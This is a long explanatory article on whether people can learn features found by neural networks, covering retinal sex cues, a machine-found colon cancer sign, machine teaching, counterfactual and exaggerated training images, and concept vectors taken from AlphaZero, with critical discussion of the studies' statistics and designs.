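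The retest is less strict than it looks, though. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which are defensible because each hypothesis named a direction in advance. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and the results for vessel length and vessel coverage would no longer be significant. The 400 photographs came from only 297 patients, and a person's two eyes tend to be alike, so the photographs provide less independent evidence than 400 photographs of different people would. They also came from the same Vancouver hospital as a third of the network's development images, so a pattern specific to that hospital could have affected the results in all four phases.

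An age difference between the patients made the retest harder than it needed to be. The Vancouver patients whose photographs trained the network were about 82 years old on average, and those in the two later sets were about 43, so a feature had to hold for both age groups.

The fourth phase shows that men's and women's retinas differ in these ways, at least in Vancouver, but not that the network uses the differences. In the earlier version of their paper, Delavari and colleagues argue that it must, because they drew every hypothesis from the network. But they could have misread a picture and still named a real difference. To test whether the network uses the ring around the disc, they could have lightened it in a man's photograph and seen whether the network's answer moved towards "female".

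### A fifteen-minute lesson

The 26 ophthalmologists were 35 years old on average and the 31 novices were 34. Everyone began with a test of 100 pairs of photographs, each showing a man's retina beside a woman's. Each pair stayed visible until the person chose the one they thought was the man's. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

The lesson took about 15 minutes. It began with a short presentation that described the differences and illustrated how they might look. These included a brighter ring around the disc in women and more prominent vessels in the upper temple-side quarter in men. Everyone then practiced on 50 pairs, with the correct photograph highlighted after each answer. Finally, they took another test of 100 pairs without feedback.

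| | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group did significantly better than chance before the lesson, and both improved by about 14 percentage points. The abstract gives the ophthalmologists' gain as d = 2.63. This d compares the gain with the spread of scores between people, so a value this large means that the improvement was consistent. It is different from d′, which measures how well someone can tell the two sexes apart.

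The improvement was consistent, with no sign that a few gifted people raised the average. If every trained person had the same 66 percent chance of getting each pair right, luck alone would spread their scores over 100 pairs with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The actual standard deviations were 4.0 for ophthalmologists and 3.7 for novices.

This may also explain a result that puzzled the researchers. Everyone took a general test of visual ability, in which people learn six invented objects and then pick them out from similar ones. Scores on this test were correlated with accuracy during practice, but not with improvement from the first retina test to the last. The correlation with practice accuracy was 0.39 for novices and 0.60 for ophthalmologists, though the ophthalmologists' figure fell to 0.2 without one unusual participant. Delavari and colleagues suggest that the ability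 helps people to learn, and that learning mostly stops when feedback does. They cite a study of blood cell images with the same pattern. A simpler possibility is that final scores barely differed between people, which left little variation for any ability test to predict, but scores during practice varied nearly twice as much as luck would explain.

It is harder to explain why accuracy fell from practice to the final test, especially among the novices, who dropped 14 points. The practice pairs may have been easier. In the published procedure, the researchers don't explain how they chose those pairs, or whether any of the photographs reappeared in the final test, where people might have remembered the answer.

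### How much of the cue people learned

The table below gives d′ values for people and networks. These values do not appear in the papers but were calculated from the published results with the formula AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

| | 2AFC accuracy or AUC | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before the lesson | 0.516 | 0.06 |
| Ophthalmologists after the lesson | 0.659 | 0.58 |
| Novices after the lesson | 0.662 | 0.59 |
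| VGG16, public photographs | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| VGG16, Vancouver photographs | 0.728 | 0.86 |
| The group's more complex network, Vancouver photographs | 0.785 | 1.12 |
| Korot's network, UK Biobank | 0.93 | 2.09 |
| Google's network, UK Biobank and EyePACS | 0.97 | 2.66 |

After the lesson, the ophthalmologists' d′ was about a fifth of that of Google's network, so either the lesson left out most of the information that the best networks use, or people could not apply it. The comparison is rough because the tests used different photographs, and some collections are harder than others. For example, VGG16 scored 0.58 on the public photographs and 0.86 on the Vancouver ones.

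Delavari and colleagues note that their observers performed on a par with VGG16, the network that the lesson came from, and consider this consistent with people having learned everything there was to learn from it. That is possible, but the researchers did not check whether the network and the observers made errors on the same pairs. The observers matched the network's result on the public photographs, but its result on the Vancouver photographs was clearly higher.

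Ipek Oruc, who led the research, takes the gap between 66 and 100 percent as a sign that more differences remain to be discovered, according to a news story from the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health. The success of larger networks supports her. But a longer list might not help doctors much, because the undiscovered features may be as weak as the five verified ones and too many to weigh at a glance. The Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute first published the story as *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), a title that overstates what the group found.

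### Did the stated features do the teaching?

The experiment shows that the lesson worked. But the lesson combined a verbal rule with 50 rounds of feedback, and no group practised with feedback alone, so the improvement may not have come from the machine-found features.

Feedback could have mattered a lot. In *Augmented Hebbian reweighting*, Liu, Lu and Dosher (2010) trained people on a simpler visual task at two levels of difficulty. People improved with or without feedback when the task was easy enough for high accuracy, but only with feedback when accuracy was low. The Vancouver observers started at chance, so the 100 pairs they saw without feedback in the first test probably taught them little, and 50 pairs with feedback could have taught them more. Repetition alone can't be ruled out completely, since people sometimes learn without feedback (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

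The size of the five differences gives a rough idea of how far the rule alone could take someone. Nodes, branches and total length are three ways of measuring nearly the same thing, so suppose that they count as one feature with a d of 0.30. Combine it with the ring (0.24) and vessel coverage (0.19), and assume that the three are independent:

√(0.30² + 0.24² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.43

An observer who measured all three perfectly would be right in about 62 percent of pairs. Even if all five features were independent, the figure would be only 65 percent. People scored 66 percent by eye, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rule is an incomplete explanation. They may have learned something from the practice pairs that the rule left out, or they may judge how prominent the vessels look better than the measuring program does. The test pairs may also have shown larger differences than the 400 photographs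 did, which could easily happen with only 100 pairs.

The 2020 quiz, however, suggests that 50 rounds of feedback alone do not explain the Vancouver group's performance. Its participants also received a tutorial and 50 rounds of feedback, but they learned a different set of features and finished with a d′ of about 0.2. Part of the apparent gap comes from the format, since a d′ of 0.58 gives 66 percent on pairs but only 61 percent on single photographs. The gap that remains after the conversion could reflect better features in the Vancouver lesson. But each Vancouver practice trial also showed a man's and a woman's retina together, which gave learners twice as many labelled photographs and a direct comparison every time. The quiz was also online and used different images.

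The novices' results don't separate the two explanations, because people with no medical training could have learned from either the rule or the feedback. Delavari and colleagues compare them with the beginners who learned to sex chicks, and suggest that finding the right feature is harder than applying it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because no single feature in the retina is nearly as useful as the one in chicks. The best of the five retinal features would give about 58 percent accuracy on pairs if used alone.

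Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage over the novices on this task. The ophthalmologists even did slightly worse during practice, by a margin that was just statistically significant. This is encouraging for teaching machine-found cues, since it suggests that learners don't already need to be experts. But it also means that we can learn little about expertise from the study, because what the researchers taught the ophthalmologists apparently didn't require any.

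A better experiment would include a group that gets only the practice pairs and another that gets only the presentation. A third group could get the same practice with a rule that failed verification, such as "men have larger discs". If that group improved just as much, the improvement would be due to the feedback. Psychologists already study how much people can learn about medical images from feedback alone. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans used feedback to try to teach people to recognize the overall impression of an abnormal mammogram. Sha and colleagues gave novices four practice sessions with chest X-rays, and a similar course with retinas would show how much people can learn without any rule.

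As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the Vancouver experiment or a feedback-only comparison for telling sex from retinal photographs. The final test came right after the practice, so it is also unknown whether people could still do the task a week later.

### Do the features hold in other populations?

Other researchers have since measured similar features in far more eyes, though none of them set out to check the Vancouver list.

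Independent evidence supports the darker ring in men. Yamashita and colleagues had already found that, in young Japanese adults, the retina around the disc reflected more green and blue light in women, which would make it look brighter. The evidence from the Vancouver photographs is less secure. Some healthy eyes have harmless irregularities next to the disc, such as a crescent of pigment, that could distort the measurement. When Delavari and colleagues removed every photograph with such an irregularity, the difference fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). They attribute this to the smaller sample, which is reasonable because the effect was nearly as large as before.

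Other studies support the vessel features less well. Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, measured vessel density in photographs of 28,608 eyes or people from the general population and found it slightly higher in women, the opposite of what the Vancouver lesson taught. Injety, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Ethnicity-Stratified Normative Retinal Vascular Features from the UK Biobank Using Deep Learning*, studied 6,843 healthy British volunteers. Men's vessels branched in a slightly more complex way, as the lesson taught, but were narrower on average, unlike the thick vessels in the "male" pictures. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found no difference between the sexes in the density of the small vessels around the fovea. It cites one earlier study that found higher density in men and another that found higher density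 in women over 60.

These results do not directly contradict each other, because the German figure covers a narrow zone near the optic disc, while the Vancouver group counted branches across the whole photograph. Roa's group also could not correct for differences in magnification between eyes. But a difference that changes direction with the method of measurement is awkward to teach. A doctor who learned "more vessels means male" in Vancouver might do no better than guessing on German photographs, even though networks that Roa and colleagues trained on those photographs identified sex with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92.

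### The method applied to diabetic eye disease

The researchers chose sex as a test case because almost every image collection records it. They hoped to move on to signs of disease. The Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health reports that they are looking for features that might warn of stroke or dementia, and for signs of disease specific to women.

Their main published follow-up so far is the 2025 study in which Delavari and colleagues asked whether diabetic retinopathy looks different in women and men. They trained two versions of VGG16 to identify sex in diabetic eyes, one pretrained on everyday photographs and the other on the earlier task with healthy eyes. The second did slightly better, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

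The saliency maps had highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers therefore hypothesised that women with diabetes may be more prone to macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, and men to proliferative retinopathy, the late stage in which fragile new vessels grow. If this is right, it could affect how doctors screen patients.

The study stopped there, without a list of measurable features, an exploration or verification phase, or a lesson for doctors. The researchers point out that the maps can't identify which kind of damage the networks responded to. In the first study, five of the 14 hypotheses drawn from such pictures survived testing, so this study needs the same testing before anyone relies on it.

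The photographs also give reason to doubt this particular hypothesis. Only 100 of the 2,967 showed proliferative disease, and 92 percent showed mild or moderate disease, so the networks had few examples of the late stage that the hypothesis concerns. Matching the men and women for severity was sensible for training, but it means the collection can't show whether one sex reaches the late stage more often. Researchers would have to follow patients over time or compare unmatched groups to find out.

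## Teaching with chosen and altered images instead of stated rules

The Vancouver researchers described a cue to learners in words, but when a cue is hard to describe, a teacher has to rely on examples. A computer can help by choosing the examples or altering them so the cue stands out. The test most relevant to patients comes from pathology, where doctors learned to recognise a feature of bowel cancer that predicts survival.

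### A machine-found sign in bowel cancer

After surgery for stage II colorectal cancer, which has not reached the lymph nodes, a small share of patients benefit from chemotherapy, but doctors find it hard to tell which ones. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) describe a network that predicts survival from microscope slides of the tumour. They developed it using 3,652 stage II and III cases from Graz, Austria, without specifying any features to look for. During training, the network gave each patient one risk score based on 16 small image patches from their tumour. If a patient had died of the cancer, training raised their score relative to the scores of patients who had survived longer. On two sets of new patients, the network predicted five-year survival with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69.

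Nine standard facts about each patient, such as age and how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18 percent of the variation in the scores. To find out what else mattered, the researchers grouped patches by appearance. A second network, trained on everyday photographs to judge whether two images look alike, turned each patch into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then divided 100,000 patches into 200 groups with similar lists. Together, the shares of a patient's tumour in these groups explained 73 to 80 percent of the variation.

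One group of patches had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next highest was 0.97. These patches typically showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells beside a lot of fat, so the researchers named the group the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF. The amount of TAF alone predicted five-year survival with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, almost as well as the whole network. In the retina, by contrast, no single feature performed nearly as well as the best networks.

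Wulczyn and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise TAF. Two pathologists and three non-pathologists studied 50 example patches, half of them the most typical of the group and half random members of it. They practised on 50 more patches and received the algorithm's labels afterwards. In a final test of 200 new patches, half of them TAF, the pathologists matched the algorithm's label 87.0 and 90.5 percent of the time, and the others 90.0, 93.0 and 95.5 percent. If they favoured neither answer, these scores correspond to a d′ between 2.3 and 3.4, compared with about 0.6 for the people who learned to judge sex from retinal images.

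The result shows that TAF is easy to see, but it is weak evidence about teaching. Nobody took a test before the lesson, and the initials of all five participants match names on the paper's author list, so they may have known the feature already.

The two pathologists also seem to have learned a grouping slightly different from the algorithm's. They agreed with each other on 93.5 percent of patches, more than either agreed with the algorithm. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 80 percent, so they must have disagreed with the algorithm on many of the same patches.

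### Do the pathologists' scores predict survival?

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports a stricter test, using patients from another country. Two specialists in Monza, Italy, with 8 and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology, scored TAF in 258 patients with stage II or III colon cancer. They prepared by studying and discussing the example patches, looking at more examples at several magnifications, and comparing their judgements on some archived cases.

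They then examined every tumour slide under an ordinary microscope, without a computer's help and without knowing what had happened to the patients. Each pathologist independently rated TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. They gave the same rating in 72 percent of cases, and in 90 percent they agreed on whether TAF was widespread.

Two people can agree often by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

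κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For widespread TAF, κ was 0.69 and observed agreement was 90 percent, which together imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 68 percent of cases. L'Imperio and colleagues cite κ values of 0.23 to 0.28 for the invasion of small vessels by tumour cells and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, both established signs.

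Four years into follow-up, 34 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died (54 percent), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31 percent). The researchers used hazard ratios, adjusted for cancer stage, to compare death rates. A hazard ratio of 2 means patients in one group die at twice the rate of those in the other.

| Pathologists' rating | Hazard ratio, death from any cause (95% CI) | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer (95% CI) |
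|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, against the rest | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| One place, against absent | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places, against absent | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread, against absent | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The first row, the main planned analysis, showed no statistically significant result for deaths from the cancer, of which there were only 36. The other rows suggest that the extra risk comes almost entirely from widespread TAF. Widespread TAF still significantly predicted death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.79) after the researchers also adjusted for age, sex, tumour grade and other known signs.

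Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The evidence is stronger than the retina study's in one respect, because survival is an independent check on whether the cue matters. But it is also narrow. Both pathologists co-wrote the paper and worked at the same hospital, and Google helped fund and design the study. The study didn't compare them with pathologists who had not studied TAF, so we can't tell how much the lesson contributed.

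### People had found nearly the same sign

In 2021, the year Wulczyn and colleagues published TAF, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a very similar feature in colon cancer from their own observations. They called it SARIFA, short for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. A tumour has it if at least one tumour gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, directly touches fat cells at the tumour's edge.

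The two groups later compared their features in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024). The 25 most typical TAF patches all met the definition of SARIFA. Of 175 published TAF patches, 67 percent met it, and none of 125 patches without TAF did. In many of the TAF patches that did not meet it, other tissue separated the tumour from the fat. Some showed no tumour cells near the fat, only inflammation or nerve tissue that resembled them.

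The difference may matter for survival. Among 138 patients without SARIFA in an American collection, the 45 with TAF did not have significantly shorter survival than the rest. Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact with fat accounts for most of the risk. The sample is too small to rule out some extra risk from TAF without contact, and overall survival tended to be shorter in patients with TAF (p = 0.22).

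The patches showed tumour cells touching fat as well as tumour cells only near it, and nothing in them indicated which mattered. This is a general problem with teaching by example. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found a similar group of patches with inflamed fat. It warns that a group formed by a machine may mix several features, so that no precise definition fits them all.

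Stating the rule may make scoring more consistent. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) reports κ values for SARIFA in colorectal cancer of 0.77 to 0.92, above the 0.69 for widespread TAF. The pathologists and slides also differed, so the rule may not be the only reason. The meta-analysis also pooled results from 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer. All the studies used existing records, and Reitsam and Märkl's team say SARIFA still needs testing in patients followed from diagnosis.

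The overlap makes it more likely that the machine-found cue is real. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a study of over 4,000 patients, adds that direct contact between tumour and fat is more common in patients whom networks rate as high-risk. But the overlap also means that experts found most of TAF without the machine. The machine's contribution was to find it from survival data alone, without anyone suggesting that fat might be important.

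### The smallest set of examples

Wulczyn and colleagues chose their examples partly for being typical and partly at random. Machine teaching is the theory of how to choose the best examples. It assumes that the teacher already knows the rule, and the goal is to find the smallest set of examples that will teach it to a given learner.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) begins with a threshold on a line from 0 to 1. Points below the threshold are negative and the rest are positive. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the learner has to locate it to within 0.001.

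- A learner who receives random labelled points needs about 1,000 of them. With n points the average gap is about 1/n, and the threshold could lie anywhere in the gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive.
- A learner who can choose which points to ask about needs about 10. Asking about the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.
- A teacher needs only two examples, such as a negative at 0.2995 and a positive at 0.3005. Any learner whose rule fits both must put the threshold between them.

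In general, the teacher chooses a set of examples D to minimise

error of the rule learned from D + η × cost of D

where η sets how much the teacher cares about keeping the lesson short. The cost can be the number of examples or the effort they demand from a student. To calculate the first term, the teacher has to know how the learner gets from examples to a rule.

In another example from Zhu and colleagues, a learner has to find the slope θ of a line y = θx from one point, and the true slope is 2. An ordinary learner who sees x = 1 and y = 2 gets the right answer. A cautious learner shrinks every estimate towards zero by using θ = xy / (x² + λ). With λ = 0.5, the same point gives 2/1.5, or about 1.33. The teacher can correct for this by exaggerating and showing y = 3, which gives 3/1.5 = 2. The same exaggeration would mislead an ordinary learner, who would conclude that the slope is 3.

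Nobody knows the exact rule by which people learn from images, so a teacher has to assume one. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) suggests that teachers could use its theory to design the best lessons for human students, based on models of learning from cognitive psychology. One such model assumes that people classify a new object by its similarity to examples they remember. If the model is wrong, a lesson designed around it may teach people poorly.

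The two-example lesson also assumes that the learner perceives the examples exactly. If a person judged positions on the line with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05, two points 0.001 apart would appear in the wrong order about 49 percent of the time, and the person would learn almost nothing from the theoretically perfect lesson.

Photographs add a further difficulty because, unlike points on a line, they differ in more than one way. A learner who sees one patient's retina labelled "male" and another's labelled "female" cannot know which of the thousands of differences between them is related to sex.

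### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image removes most of the irrelevant differences. It is an image altered just enough to change a classifier's answer. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a paper on retinal images, describes it as an answer to the question of how a healthy person's scan would have looked if the classifier had identified it as diseased. A common way to make one has five steps:

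1. Train a classifier, for example to detect diabetic retinopathy.
2. Train a generator, a second network that produces realistic retinal images from lists of numbers. The space of all such lists is its latent space.
3. Find the list that reproduces a particular patient's photograph.
4. Adjust the numbers until the classifier's answer changes, while keeping the adjustment as small as possible.
5. Generate the new image and compare it with the original.

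The generator is needed because adjusting pixels directly tends to produce meaningless speckle. Newer methods often use a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many small steps.

The fourth step shows what the classifier relies on. For example, a classifier might use only vessel width w and disc brightness b, measured in standard deviations, and label a patient diseased when 3w + b exceeds 4. A patient with w = 1 and b = 0 scores 3, which is 1 below the threshold. The smallest combined change that reaches the threshold is 0.3 in width and 0.1 in brightness, because 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. The altered image therefore changes width three times as much as brightness, in proportion to their weights. It also shows that the vessels became wider, whereas a saliency map would only highlight them.

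An altered image may still change several visual attributes at once. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, summarises a method that Lang and colleagues published in 2024 to separate them. They trained a classifier and then an image generator called StylEx, which they applied to retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye and chest X-rays. The method automatically finds the attributes that matter most and makes pictures of them. People then look at the pictures and propose explanations.

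The pictures can help expose a spurious cue. Suppose a classifier identifies women from photographs of the outside of the eye, and the lashes get darker in images altered to move its answer towards "female". Anyone looking at these images would suspect that the classifier was relying on mascara.

However, the pictures cannot confirm that a cue is genuine. According to the review, Lang's method does not establish causes, and social factors and biases in the data can complicate the results. If the sick patients in a collection tend to be older, for example, an altered image may add signs of ageing. A cue found this way still needs to be retested on new photographs, as in Vancouver, where retesting eliminated four of the nine features.

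For teaching, an original image and its counterfactual are rather like the two points on either side of the threshold. They show the same eye with as little changed as possible, so the learner has fewer differences to consider. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* suggests using such images to train medical professionals. But a change just large enough to alter a classifier's answer may be too small for people to notice, so a teacher might have to exaggerate it.

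### Exaggerating the cue for beginners

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, tested exaggeration on people. Their method uses a network to choose the images people train on and to make those images easier to recognise. The network itself has undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on images altered slightly to fool it. Changing such a network's answer usually requires changes to the image that people can see too.

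For each training image, the network produces a score for the correct category. Talbot and colleagues used this score as a measure of difficulty, because images with high scores were generally easier for people. They also adjusted the pixels to raise the score, as the Vancouver researchers had, but strictly limited the total change.

They first checked that the altered images were easier to recognise. People saw photographs of 16 familiar kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each and identified 75 percent of the originals and up to 84 percent of the altered versions. Three ordinary ways of improving contrast and lighting made no significant difference.

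In the main experiments, novices recruited online learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign from precancerous colon tissue. Each category had an arbitrary Greek name, so that nobody could guess from the label. Each group usually had about 30 people. Everyone had 128 training trials with feedback, in eight blocks of 16, and then 40 test trials without feedback. The test images were new, unaltered and randomly chosen.

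The control group trained on randomly chosen, unaltered images. The L-WISE group began with strongly altered images from the easiest tenth of each category. In each of the next five blocks, the limit on alteration halved and harder images became available. The last two training blocks used unaltered images of any difficulty.

On the final test, the L-WISE group scored 60 percent on moths and 47 percent on skin lesions, while the control group scored 47 percent and 38 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent on both tasks. Talbot and colleagues report the gains as increases in the margin above chance: 58 percent for moths, 72 percent for skin lesions and 33 percent for colon tissue. The 72 percent increase amounts to about nine percentage points of accuracy. Training also took 20 to 23 percent less time, although everyone completed the same number of trials.

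### Does an exaggerated cue teach the real one?

People who train on exaggerated images might learn only to recognise the exaggeration. To find out, Talbot and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on the moth and skin tasks. Some groups saw altered images that had not been selected for difficulty, and others saw easier images that had not been altered. The researchers also shuffled the images for some groups, so that the training no longer went from easy to hard.

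| Training images | Moths: test accuracy | Moths: training minutes | Skin lesions: test accuracy | Skin lesions: training minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered (control) | 47% | 14.0 | 38% | 13.5 |
| Exaggerated, then gradually normal | 58% | 11.8 | 45% | 13.1 |
| Exaggerated, shuffled | 53% | 15.1 | 39% | 13.3 |
| Unaltered, easy to hard | 49% | 13.9 | 44% | 11.5 |
| Unaltered, mostly easier, shuffled | 58% | 12.6 | 45% | 11.0 |
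| Exaggerated and selected (L-WISE) | 60% | 11.1 | 47% | 10.5 |

Exaggeration alone improved the novices' accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points for moths and 7 for skin lesions. The training worked best when the exaggeration faded gradually. When the same images were shown in shuffled order, the gain fell to 6 points for moths and almost disappeared for skin lesions. People may need to see the exaggerated cue first and then practise finding it at its normal strength.

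But choosing easier real images, in shuffled order, worked just as well as exaggeration. Combining the two methods shortened training further but did not significantly raise accuracy above the better versions of either one. If some real images show a cue clearly, a teacher could therefore use those and avoid the risk of distortion. Exaggeration should be more useful for a cue that no real image shows clearly, but the experiments did not test one.

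Strong alteration tended to turn the images of benign moles into smooth, uniform blobs. This exaggerates a real difference from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that often has an irregular shape, but it also hides how varied benign moles are. A student who took the pictures literally might become suspicious of any mole that was not smooth, having learned too strong a rule, like the ordinary learner who sees y = 3.

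A network may also exaggerate a spurious cue, and this study's test might not have revealed it. The training and test images came from the same collections, so a pattern peculiar to one collection could have raised scores on both. The skin images were overwhelmingly of pale skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that their method might make melanomas look more like those found on pale skin, and so teach students to miss them on darker skin.

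The study is also limited evidence about teaching experts, because its learners were beginners learning distinctions that specialists already make. Even after the full L-WISE training, they misclassified more than half of the skin lesions. A dermatologist already knows the obvious signs, so exaggerating them would probably help much less. An unfamiliar cue might also conflict with habits that a beginner doesn't have.

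## Teaching grandmasters chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tried to teach four of the world's best chess players ideas that the researchers thought human players did not have.

The lessons covered concepts rather than perceptual cues. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge if it helps someone solve a task, including in new cases, and a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can find the beak on an unfamiliar bird.

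The chess concepts motivate a plan, a deliberate series of moves. Nobody can point to such a concept in a single position, the way they could point to a beak, because it shows only as the game develops over the next several moves. A learner's answers are also harder to mark. Whether a retina belongs to a man can be checked in the patient's file, but there is no such record of the best move in a chess position, so the researchers used AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer.

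### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero has two parts, which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) describe in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. One is a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs:

(p, r) = f(position)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and r is the expected result of the game.

The other part is a search program that uses Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies, starting from the current position. It repeatedly follows a promising line of play, runs the network on the position it reaches, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. After many repetitions, it chooses a move using each line's visit count and estimated value.

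The network starts with random settings and learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself, without using any human games. Training moves p towards the probabilities that the search produced, and r towards the actual results.

### Human concepts in the network

Since AlphaZero learned chess without learning from people, its network might have represented the game in a way completely foreign to them. McGrath and colleagues tested this using concepts that players already have, such as king safety or whether a player still has both bishops. Each concept had to be a formula that a computer could calculate. Some formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that contains many human ideas, and the researchers wrote another 116.

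For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe on the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given position. A linear probe multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict the concept. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

Probes predicted many of the concepts from the network's activations, though not perfectly. The network's implicit values for the pieces also approached those taught to beginners. A probe shows only that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. Even so, the results suggest that AlphaZero learned much of what people know about chess through self-play.

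The probes revealed less about the later layers. Their accuracy typically rose over the first half of the network and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts. They also used a method that needs no labels to split the later layers' activity into recurring patterns, but could not explain most of these patterns.

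A probe can't identify an unknown concept, because someone has to know the concept already to supply the labels. McGrath and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether it was possible to learn something beyond human knowledge. Five of them and one other person then tried to do this.

### Finding a vector for a plan

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's latent space, the space of its internal activations. They represent this direction as a concept vector v, which has one weight for each activation in a layer. If a position produces the activations z, the strength of the concept is v·z, the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by its weight. A linear probe uses the same arithmetic, but the researchers had no labels from which to learn the weights.

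They used AlphaZero's search instead. When AlphaZero chooses a move, the search has found one line of play that it rates highest and others that it rates lower. If the chosen line serves a concept, the concept should be stronger along that line than along a rejected one. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a rejected line. The vector should then satisfy

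v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

Many different vectors can satisfy these conditions. A unit of knowledge should contain nothing irrelevant, so the researchers looked for a vector with few non-zero weights. They did this by minimising its L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of its weights:

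‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

Suppose that a layer has only three activations and the two lines are two moves long:

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, after one move | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rejected line, after one move | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chosen line, after two moves | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rejected line, after two moves | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the chosen line a score of 3 after one move and 4 after two, against 2 for the other line each time. The vector (1.5, 1, 0.5) also puts the chosen line ahead at both steps, but its L1 norm is 3 instead of 1, so the method would reject it.

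The formula in the article can be solved by a vector of all zeros, which gives both lines a score of 0, satisfies every inequality, and has the smallest possible L1 norm. A working version must exclude this answer, for example by requiring a minimum lead. If the chosen line has to lead by at least 1 at each step, the best answer in the example is (1, 0, 0).

A vector could also fit one pair of lines by luck. The layer Schut and colleagues used most had 16,384 activations. If each were equally likely to be higher in either line, then on average one of them would be higher in the chosen line in all of 14 independent comparisons, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The researchers reduced this risk by contrasting the chosen line with rejected lines that branched off at several different points. This also made it less likely that one vector would mix several concepts.

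Once they had a vector v, they searched for prototypes, which are other positions where AlphaZero's chosen line scores at least as high on v as a rejected line at every step. Each prototype can serve as a chess puzzle with AlphaZero's line as the solution. In one, White's strongest pieces are lined up against Black's king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

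### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. To find more advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions where AlphaZero and a slightly earlier version of it chose different moves. The later version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so it would score about 61 percent in a match against the earlier one. The researchers then applied two filters.

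The first filter was teachability, which the researchers measured by training the student network described earlier on some of a concept's prototypes. The training minimised a standard measure of the difference between the teacher's move probabilities, πₜ, and the student's, πₛ:

KL(πₜ, πₛ) = Σ πₜ(m) × log(πₜ(m) / πₛ(m)), summed over the possible moves m

The measure is zero when the two agree exactly. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

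Any examples of strong play might improve a weak player, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's test positions. By contrast, after 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the test positions as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

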